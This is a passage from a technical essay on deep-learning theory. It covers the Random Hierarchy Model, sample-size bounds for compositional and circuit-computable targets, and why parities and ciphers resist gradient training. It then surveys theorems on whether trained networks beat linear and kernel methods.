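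In 2016, Elchanan Mossel proposed learning tasks in which a class label generates the input through a hierarchy of rules. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues turned this idea into the Random Hierarchy Model, an experiment with a known answer, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023).

The model is a small artificial grammar with L levels, each with its own vocabulary of v symbols. Every symbol can expand into any of m tuples of b symbols from the level below, and the m tuples that share a parent are synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues draw these expansion rules at random once and then keep them fixed. Each example starts as a class label, which expands by one of its m rules, chosen at random. The resulting symbols expand in the same way, and after L rounds the example is a string of d = b^L symbols. The task is to recover the label from the string. No tuple has two parents,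 so every generated string has exactly one correct label.

With b = 2, L = 3 and v = m = 8, and with eight classes, the strings have eight symbols and there are 8^8, or 16.8 million, of them. Deep networks, both convolutional and fully connected, learned tasks of this kind from about

n = (number of classes) · m^L = (number of classes) · d^(log m/log b)

examples, or 4,096 in this case. This is a power of the input length d. Networks with one hidden layer instead needed a fixed fraction of all possible strings, which is exponential in d. So did deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where the weights hardly move during training and the network behaves like a kernel method.

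The number m^L comes from comparing a signal with noise. In the example grammar, 8³ = 512 sequences of choices lead from a given class to the 64 possible values of one pair of neighbouring symbols at the bottom, or eight sequences per value on average. Because the rules are random, the true frequencies of these values differ between classes by about 1/√8, or 35%. In a sample of 4,096 strings, each combination of a class and a value also occurs about eight times, so chance variation is about 35% as well. With fewer strings, chance variation is larger than the difference between classes. Adding a level to the grammar multiplies the number of sequences by m, which weakens the signal by a factor of √m and raises the required sample size by a factor of m.

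Once these correlations are visible, a network can detect synonyms, because tuples that are synonyms occur equally often with any given class. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. The layers above the first stopped responding to the swaps at about the sample size where the test error fell. If a network treats all synonyms alike, each tuple acts as one symbol, and the string is effectively b times shorter.

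This experiment separates composition from the other explanations of the gap. In the example, every possible string occurs, so the data have no low-dimensional structure. Changing a single symbol can change the label, so the target is not smooth, and the label depends on all the symbols. However, the grammar is much tidier than real data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that relies on the model, proposes extending it to grammars with ambiguous strings, where a learner would need the wider context to work out the most likely structure.

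For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives 10 · 5³ = 1,250 to 10 · 15³ = 33,750 images. They find this comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, and with two to four levels the range would be 250 to 506,250. The estimate shows that hierarchy could explain the sample size, but it is too flexible to test that explanation.

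The model's learning curve also differs in shape from measured ones. Its error stays near the level of guessing and then drops steeply, whereas measured curves are often close to power laws. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers rules that differ in frequency. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), classification error then follows a power law if the frequencies of the rules at one level do. A simple count suggests why. If the k-th most common rule has a frequency of order k^(−(1+a)), then n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n^(1/(1+a)) rules. The remaining rules have a total frequency of order n^(−a/(1+a)), and the error is of the same order.

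### Hierarchies in language

Predicting missing symbols also reveals the hierarchy, but it takes more examples. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares several ways of learning the same grammar. Every rule on the path between a tuple and the symbol the network must predict weakens their correlation and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. Learning the highest hidden level therefore takes v·m^(L+1) examples.

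They then let the learner predict its own hidden symbols. Once it has grouped the lowest tuples into synonyms, it replaces each tuple with its group's label and predicts neighbouring labels instead of the original symbols. The path now contains three rules at every level, so v·m³ examples are enough at any depth, up to logarithmic factors. They proved this for a clustering algorithm, under conditions on the grammar, and confirmed the exponent of m in experiments with a neural network. With b = 2 and ten levels, a string has 1,024 symbols. If v = 8 and m = 4, predicting the original symbols takes about 34 million strings, while predicting hidden symbols takes on the order of 512.

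The number of examples needed to learn a hierarchical task therefore depends on the training method as well as the hierarchy. Ordinary training needs m^L examples for classification, but a different method can need far fewer.

Real text has no known grammar, so *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* uses only how fast correlations and uncertainty fall with distance. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025, which agrees with the measured curves. The prediction assumes that once there is enough text to detect correlations over some distance, the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance. A model could not quickly learn an arbitrary function of the last 20 tokens. The researchers expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, but found that their deep network learned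 fast enough for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Their data sets tested the theory only up to distances of a few tens of tokens.

The exponent may not be a limit for every architecture. The same researchers point out that convolutional networks can beat transformers on simple hierarchical languages because convolutional networks apply the same rule at every position. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) focuses on this comparison.

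A more direct test is to build a language model in the shape of a tree and see how well it predicts real text. In *What's in a Tree?* (2026), Das, Cagnetta and colleagues trained such models on 529 million tokens of TinyStories. The models merge neighbouring tokens, then merge the results, and learn the hidden features from data. With contexts of up to about eight tokens, they predicted the next token as well as the best estimate of what is possible. They also beat shallow transformers of the same size. Deep transformers did better with longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested, though Das and colleagues caution that poor optimisation of the trees could explain the difference. The results support a simple tree as a description of short stretches of simple stories, but the evidence for longer text is weaker.

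### Efficient computation and short programs

Efficient computability is a general reason to expect compositional targets. Tomaso Poggio has argued that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, meaning it is a composition of functions that each take few inputs. A computer program works in small steps, each of which reads only a few bits. Unrolling a fast program gives a circuit of two-input gates whose size is not much larger than the program's running time. People label photographs in under a second, so an efficient procedure for labeling them presumably exists.

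This is a real restriction because most functions have no small circuit. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^1,048,576 functions with a yes-or-no output. Circuits of 10,000 gates can compute at most about 2^306,000 of them.

The same kind of count limits the number of samples. Suppose that the target is one of M functions and the labels contain no noise. A particular wrong function with an error rate above r agrees with all n examples with probability at most (1 − r)^n ≤ e^(−rn). The probability that any such function survives is therefore at most M·e^(−rn), and it is below δ if

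n ≥ (log M + log(1/δ))/r.

There are at most (16·(S + d)²)^S circuits with S gates and d input bits, since each gate computes one of 16 functions of two wires. If S is at least d, then log M is of order S·log S, and so is the number of samples for a fixed error rate. For a million gates, 65,536 input bits and an error rate of 1%, which corresponds to ε = 0.1, about three billion examples are enough. The bound does not depend on depth. Gates output exactly 0 or 1, so small errors cannot grow from level to level as they can in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem.

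Efficient computability thus removes the curse of dimensionality for a learner with unlimited computing time, but it does not explain ImageNet's sample size. With 1.2 million examples, learning to answer a yes-or-no question about photographs with an error rate of 10% is guaranteed only for circuits of up to about 4,200 gates. A grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 401,408 bits at eight bits per pixel, and a circuit that small can read only 2% of them.

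A program can be much shorter than its circuit, because it can repeat the same instructions at every position. There are about 2^K programs of K bits, so the bound becomes roughly K·log 2/r. For the same error rate, 1.2 million photographs are enough if some program of about 21 kilobytes answers the question. Nobody knows whether such a program exists. AlexNet's weights take up about 2 billion bits, but many of those bits may be unnecessary.

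Some researchers go further and regard deep learning as an approximate search for short programs that fit the data. Their best evidence comes from examining how trained networks work internally. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples, then began to answer correctly on new ones as its weights came to implement an algorithm based on trigonometric identities. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) found that a network trained to classify photographs detected dog heads by combining the outputs of detectors for eyes, snouts and fur.

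Critics answer that every network is a program and that all networks with the same architecture have equally long descriptions, so it is unclear in what sense training favors short ones. Defenders reply that a network with many inactive or redundant units behaves like a smaller one, but concede that they have no precise definition of this effective program. The critics also note that architecture and data augmentation greatly affect accuracy, which would be surprising if a general bias toward short programs were the main reason networks generalize well. Clear examples like the addition network are also rare. The hypothesis is plausible for some networks, but it can't be used to predict a sample size without a way to measure the length of the effective program.

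### Parities and ciphers

Some functions with very short programs, such as ciphers, are practically impossible to learn from examples. A cipher scrambles its input in many rounds of simple steps, each acting on a few bits, and a key of, say, 128 bits determines the whole function. If wrong keys give outputs that look like coin tosses, 150 random examples of a single output bit almost certainly rule out every key but the right one. But a fast learner that could predict that bit on the next example better than chance would break the cipher, so no such learner exists for a secure cipher.

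In a parity problem, the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some unknown subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. A tree can compute it by combining bits in pairs with the function x + y − 2xy, which returns 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. This function has two inputs and is infinitely smooth, so parity belongs to Schmidt-Hieber's class.

If a parity depends on 10 of 100 bits, there are 1.7 × 10^13 candidate subsets, and 50 random examples are enough to identify the right one with about 98% probability. A computer can find it by linear algebra if the labels contain no errors. Gradient-based training does much worse because any two different parities are uncorrelated under random inputs. Even a guess with nine of the ten bits right predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so the network gets little guidance towards the right subset.

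Cagnetta and colleagues produced the same difficulty in their hierarchy by choosing rules under which every tuple occurs equally often with every class, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, the task becomes parity, as *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also notes. Deep convolutional networks whose structure matched the hierarchy did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly with more than two symbols.

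The trees in the two experiments have the same depth and the same number of inputs per component, so composition alone does not determine whether a network can learn a function. In the learnable version, small parts of the input carry some information about the label, whereas nine of the ten relevant bits in a ten-bit parity carry none. Photographs are probably like the learnable version, since a patch of fur makes "dog" more likely than "fire engine".

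## Whether trained networks reach the faster rates, 2019 to 2026

As parities and ciphers show, a network may be able to represent a function that no practical training method can find. Most theorems with fast rates do not address this problem. They concern the network that fits the training data best among all networks of a chosen size, which nobody computes because the training error has many local minima. Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, state that they assume "an ideal optimization". Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) survey these theorems in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* and conclude that none of them is about the estimator that training returns.

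Much less is proved about networks as people train them, and a good part of it is negative.

### Why linear methods stay slow

A linear estimator predicts

f̂(x) = Y₁·φ₁(x) + … + Yₙ·φₙ(x),

where the functions φᵢ may depend on the training inputs in any way, but not on the outputs. Such an estimator does no better on a class than on the larger class of all averages of its members, the fact behind Nishimura and Suzuki's comparison with networks. Hayakawa and Suzuki give a short proof.

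Let h = ½f + ½g be the average of two possible targets. If the target is h, the error of the estimate at x is a noise term plus

h(X₁)·φ₁(x) + … + h(Xₙ)·φₙ(x) − h(x).

This expression is linear in h, so it is the average of the same expression for f and for g. Squaring is convex, and the expected squared error R therefore satisfies

R(h) ≤ ½R(f) + ½R(g).

The same holds for any weighted average of any number of functions. If the set of all such averages, called the convex hull, is much harder to learn than the class itself, no linear estimator can learn the class quickly.

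Functions on an interval with a single jump are a simple example. Averages of many upward and downward steps can approximate any function whose total rise and fall is bounded. On that larger class the squared error of a linear estimator falls no faster than n^(−1/2), so the same limit applies to single steps. For example, a moving average with a window of width h blurs the jump, which adds a squared error of order h, and leaves noise of order 1/(nh). Setting h = n^(−1/2) balances the two. A window that narrowed only near the jump would do better, but the jump can be located only from the outputs, which a linear estimator cannot use to choose its window.

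The best-fitting deep network has squared error of order (log n)³/n on this class. With constants set to 1, this bound falls below n^(−1/2) only after about 24 million samples, so the proved advantage is asymptotic.

Single steps have one input and no curse of dimensionality. To see the effect in high dimension, suppose the target is one of the 161,700 orthogonal waves in 100 dimensions from the discussion of fixed bases, scaled to root-mean-square size 1. Apart from noise, a linear estimate is a combination of the n functions φᵢ, so it has the same limitation as a basis of n fixed terms. Every linear estimator therefore has a squared error of at least

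1 − n/161,700

on some wave, and 80,000 samples still leave half of it. A method that compares the outputs with each wave in turn and keeps the best match needs only about 500 samples if the noise has standard deviation 1. (This search is not gradient descent, which may have as much trouble finding the right wave as it has with parities.)

Suzuki and Nitanda use the same convex-hull argument for their bound on functions with one relevant direction. Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak proved in 2023, according to Banerjee and Sarkar, that every linear estimator suffers from the curse of dimensionality on a class of functions that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks learn at a nearly optimal rate.

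### Networks so wide that they become kernel methods

These limits also apply to very wide networks with suitably large initial weights, which train in the lazy regime. Such a network stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The derivatives in ∇f(x; w₀) act as features of the input that stay fixed during training, and the corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel. Suzuki and Akiyama (2020) point out in *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent* that training with squared error in this regime gives a linear estimator, with either a ridge penalty or early stopping. The convex-hull bound therefore applies at any depth. Such a network can reach Stone's rate only on classes where a kernel method can, and it cannot reach the fast rates for targets with unknown directions or jumps.

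Suzuki and Akiyama also prove that when a network's features change during training, its worst-case squared error can fall faster than that of any linear estimator. Their algorithm is gradient descent on a wide two-layer network, with a penalty on the squared weights and fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The noise lets the weights escape poor local minima, and their distribution approaches a Bayesian posterior. The squared error falls faster than n^(−1/2). The advantage over linear estimators appears even in fairly low dimension, and Suzuki and Akiyama attribute it to the model's non-convexity.

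The assumptions are favourable, though. The target is a two-layer network of the same form as the learner, with infinitely many units whose contributions shrink at a prescribed rate. This makes the class of targets smaller than Barron's. The activation functions must also be bounded and three times differentiable, which excludes ReLUs.

### Maximum error when a small network fits

It might seem that a target is easy to learn whenever a small network approximates it well. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2023), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, show that this depends on how one measures the error. Their class contains every function that ReLU networks of depth L, with W weights of size at most 1, approximate to within W^(−α) everywhere on the cube, for every W. For even L, the best attainable maximum error from n function values is, up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent,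 of order

n^(−β), with β = (1/d) · α/(L/2 + α).

β never exceeds 1/d, however large α is, so the number of samples is at least of order ε^(−d). With d = 10, L = 4, α = 2 and all constants set to 1, ten weights are enough to approximate the target to within 0.01, but finding such an approximation takes 10^40 samples. The bound holds for every algorithm that uses function values, including randomised ones such as stochastic gradient descent, and noise can only increase the number of samples needed.

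The reason is that a small network can hide a bump. Let Λ(t) be the tent max(0, 1 − |t|), which three ReLU units can compute. The function

max(0, Λ(4(x₁ − a₁)) + … + Λ(4(x_d − a_d)) − (d − 1))

equals 1 at the point a and is zero as soon as one coordinate differs from that of a by ¼ or more. In 100 dimensions it takes 301 units, yet it is nonzero on at most a fraction 2^(−100) of the cube, so samples miss it just as they miss the small caps on the sphere. (The limit on the size of the weights makes steep bumps more expensive or lower, which is why α and L appear in the exponent.)

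Missing this bump hardly affects the root-mean-square error, and the exponents in Grohs and Voigtlaender's bounds for that error do not involve d. Some algorithm reaches an error of order n^(−1/(2+2/α)), again up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent, and no algorithm does better than n^(−3/2). In the example with α = 2, an error of 0.01 takes about a million exact function values instead of 10^40. However, the theorem does not provide a fast algorithm.

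For classical smoothness classes, the number of bits needed to describe a function and the number of samples needed to find it grow at the same rate when error is measured by its maximum. In Grohs and Voigtlaender's class, the number of samples grows faster, because a bump whose position takes few bits to describe can still take many samples to find.

### ReLUs and smooth activations

Maximum error matters when a prediction must be reliable for every input, for example in choosing a treatment for an individual patient. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) study the maximum error of the best-fitting ReLU network when the target is smooth. They assume favorable conditions, with inputs uniform on the cube, bounded noise, bounded network weights and estimates of bounded slope, and they let the network's width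 and depth grow as suitable powers of n. Even then, however smooth the targets are, the expected maximum error for some target is at least of order n^(−1/(d+1)).

For d = 10 and targets of smoothness 10, Stone's theorem gives a best possible maximum error of order n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. With constants set to 1, reaching a maximum error of 0.1 takes 1,000 samples at that rate and 10^11 at the ReLU network's rate. Yet the same network, if suitably sized, has the optimal rate for root-mean-square error.

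A version of the bump argument explains the disagreement. Suppose the estimate is off by δ at one point and its error has bounded slope. The error is then at least δ/2 in a ball of radius proportional to δ, and this ball adds about δ^(d+2) to the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is r, the maximum error can therefore be as large as about r^(1/(d+2)). For d = 10, a root-mean-square error of 0.001 is compatible with a maximum error of 0.3.

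If the error has smoothness a, a spike of height δ must be at least about δ^(1/a) wide. It adds about δ^(2+d/a) to the mean squared error, so its height is at most of order

r^(a/(2a+d)).

As a grows, this approaches √r, the root-mean-square error. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so it may contain a sharp spike even if the target has none.

Ding and colleagues therefore study smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble the ReLU with its corner rounded off and are common in current language models. For compositional targets, they prove that the maximum error of the best-fitting smooth network falls at a rate whose exponent depends on the component functions, not on d.

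The theorem requires more than smooth activations. It restricts the fit to networks whose derivatives of every order m are at most (A·m)^m for some constant A, and it assumes that this restricted set contains a good approximation to the target. Ding and colleagues prove a similar derivative bound for their approximating networks, but only outside a small part of the cube. In their simulations, smooth networks had smaller errors than ReLU networks. However, the theorem describes the best fit, which is not necessarily the network that training finds.

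### Solutions that large steps allow

Gradient descent with a large step size η can settle only at flat minima of the training loss. Near a minimum, along a direction of curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows if λ is above 2/η. Many researchers have suspected that this flatness is why trained networks predict well.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, test the idea for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball. They show that flatness limits a weighted sum of the units' sizes. A unit that switches on at distance t from the centre has a weight of about

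(1 − t)^(d+2).

For d = 10, a unit that switches on halfway to the boundary counts 1/4,096 as much as one that switches on at the centre. It responds to so few training points that it barely affects the curvature, so it can be very large. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many directions in which to place such units.

On the class of functions with a bounded weighted sum, no estimator has a squared error that falls faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Stable solutions that fit the data well enough improve with more data, but their guaranteed rate is even slower, n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)). These theorems do not determine which stable solution gradient descent reaches, but they rule out flatness alone as an explanation of good performance in high dimension, at least for this network and these inputs.

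The experiments suggest that training can lead to a bad solution. The target was a linear function of ten inputs, with 512 examples and noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights), each unit responded to at most 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.1. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.083, the variance of the target. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. In five dimensions, the squared error fell only as about n^(−0.1) without weight decay, but faster than n^(−0.5) with it. The two setups also used different step sizes, so weight decay may not explain all of the improvement.

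Weight decay should help because it limits the plain sum of the ReLU units' sizes, |v|·‖w‖, in which a unit near the boundary counts fully. Multiplying a unit's input weights w by a positive number and dividing its output weight v by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Among these rescalings, the penalty v² + ‖w‖² is smallest when its two terms are equal, where it is 2|v|·‖w‖. Limiting the sum gives a Barron-type class, with an exponent that does not worsen as d grows. But the guarantee is for the network that minimises the penalised error, so it again assumes a perfect optimiser.

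### The time that training takes

Even unlimited data would not make every smooth target quick to learn. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on networks with one hidden layer. They use the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over the units and the features do change during training. For every whole number r below d/2, there is a target with r continuous derivatives for which the squared error cannot fall faster than

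t^(−4r/(d−2r)),

where t is the training time. The result holds for any number of units, even infinitely many, and for any number of samples. For d = 100, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, with constants set to 1, the required time is 10^49. For r = 10 it is 10^4.

The proof uses r-smooth functions so far from Barron's class that a network with Barron norm κ has a root-mean-square error of at least about κ^(−2r/(d−2r)). Under gradient flow, the mean squared size of the weights grows at most in proportion to training time t, which limits how fast the Barron norm can grow and therefore how fast the error can fall. The argument does not apply to targets that already have a moderate Barron norm, and it may not apply to deeper networks, which the theorem does not cover.

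### Gradient descent at Stone's rate

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, prove a positive result for plain gradient descent on a deep network. If the target is s-smooth, the expected squared error is at most of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)+δ) for every δ > 0.

If the inputs lie on a p-dimensional manifold, p replaces d. The inputs must be bounded and very large outputs must be rare. The examples may depend on one another, as long as the dependence fades exponentially with their distance in the sequence.

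The network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of many small networks with logistic activations. The weights inside the small networks start at random values, and the output weights start at zero. With enough small networks, some happen to start with nearly the right inner weights, and gradient descent only needs to give those suitable output weights. In this line of work, the relevant inner weights stay close to their initial values, and Kohler and colleagues remark that training them is not important.

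Finding good weights by chance takes many attempts, so the theorem requires a number of small networks that grows as a large power of the sample size n. For a Lipschitz function of one variable, the exponent is about 106, so 100 samples would need more than 10^212 small networks. For ten variables, the exponent is above three million. The exponent depends on the ambient dimension even if the data lie on a manifold. The number of gradient steps grows faster still, as the number of small networks to the power 3/2.

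The theorem also does not show an advantage over older methods. The average of two s-smooth functions is s-smooth with the same constant, so this class is convex, and restricting to linear methods does not worsen the rate. Local polynomials reach the same rate with far less computation. Deep networks should have an advantage on the compositional class, which is not convex. According to Kohler and colleagues, it is still unknown whether gradient descent achieves the compositional rates without exponentially large networks or exponentially many steps.

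### Choosing weights at random

The crude rule of Madhow and Wang, a random choice among all weight settings that fit the data, avoids the question of how gradient descent behaves. Suppose that the fit must be within a small tolerance τ, that a network of width w and depth k approximates the target to within τ/2, and that the learner uses a larger network of width W and depth D. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random choice is off by more than τ is at most of order

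w·k·W·D/n,

apart from logarithms.

The argument resembles the earlier one for small circuits, but uses volumes instead of counts. Let q be the fraction of all weight settings that nearly reproduce the target. These all fit the n examples. The settings that also fit the examples but are wrong on more than a fraction r of inputs have an expected volume of at most e^(−rn). Once n is well above log(1/q)/r, nearly all the volume of settings that fit the examples belongs to settings that are wrong on at most a fraction r of inputs.

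The remaining step is to show that q is not too small. Fixing the weights that lead into w units of each layer, about w·W·D in all, is enough to copy the small network inside the large one. The other weights, most of the W²·D in the network, can take any value because their units don't affect the output. For w = 10, k = 5, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the network has about 10 million weights, but w·k·W·D is only 500,000. If we ignore constants and logarithms, 50 million examples would reduce the share of wrong predictions to 1%.

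This suggests that part of the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture, regardless of the optimiser. The theorem also covers cases where some labels are wrong, even though the random network must fit those too. If a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the error is at most of order W·ρ. For a width of 1,000, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

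The rule does not remove the curse of dimensionality for general smooth functions. For an s-smooth target of d variables, Madhow and Wang's bound on the average absolute error is of order n^(−s/(s+2d)), which is n^(−1/21) for a Lipschitz function of ten variables. Nobody has shown that gradient descent chooses weights in a similar way.

### How the results fit together

| Result | Error | Targets | Estimator | Finding |
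|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayakawa and Suzuki | mean square | single steps | any linear method | no faster than n^(−1/2) |
| Grohs and Voigtlaender | maximum | close to small networks | any algorithm | at least order ε^(−d) samples |
| Ding and colleagues | maximum | smooth | best-fitting ReLU network | no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)) |
| Ding and colleagues | maximum | compositional | best-fitting smooth network | exponent free of d |
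| Liang and colleagues | mean square | representable by stable solutions | any estimator | no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) |
| Na and Yang | mean square | r-smooth | gradient flow, one hidden layer | no faster than t^(−4r/(d−2r)) |
| Suzuki and Akiyama | mean square | two-layer networks | noisy gradient descent | faster than any linear method |
| Kohler and colleagues | mean square | s-smooth | gradient descent, enormous network | nearly Stone's rate |
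| Madhow and Wang | share of inputs off by more than τ | close to small networks | random choice among good fits | about w·k·W·D/n |

These findings are consistent with one another. Grohs and Voigtlaender's pessimistic and optimistic results are about the same functions and differ only in the error measure. Most of the evidence for deep learning's success, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly, is about average performance. The bounds on maximum error therefore do little to explain that success or cast doubt on it, but they matter more for scientific computing and medicine.

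Of the many networks that fit the data, Liang and colleagues allow for the worst stable solution, with noise in every label, whereas Madhow and Wang draw a typical solution and need nearly all labels to be correct. Na and Yang's theorem is compatible with Kohler and colleagues' theorem because the number of gradient steps in Kohler and colleagues' theorem is a power of n, and for general smooth targets n is itself exponential in d/s at a fixed accuracy.

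No theorem in the table covers a standard network, ordinary training and a realistic task together. Among the results that beat linear methods, Suzuki and Akiyama's comes closest to ordinary training, but its targets are networks of the same form as the learner. Kohler and colleagues analyse plain gradient descent, but on a network that could not be built in practice. Compositions of simple functions are probably the most plausible description of photographs, but the fast rates for them hold only for the network that best fits the data.

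A theorem extending those rates to efficient gradient descent could not cover every compositional function, because ciphers are compositional too. It would need a further condition on the target, perhaps that its small parts are informative, as in the learnable hierarchies. Somebody would then have to check that condition on real photographs.
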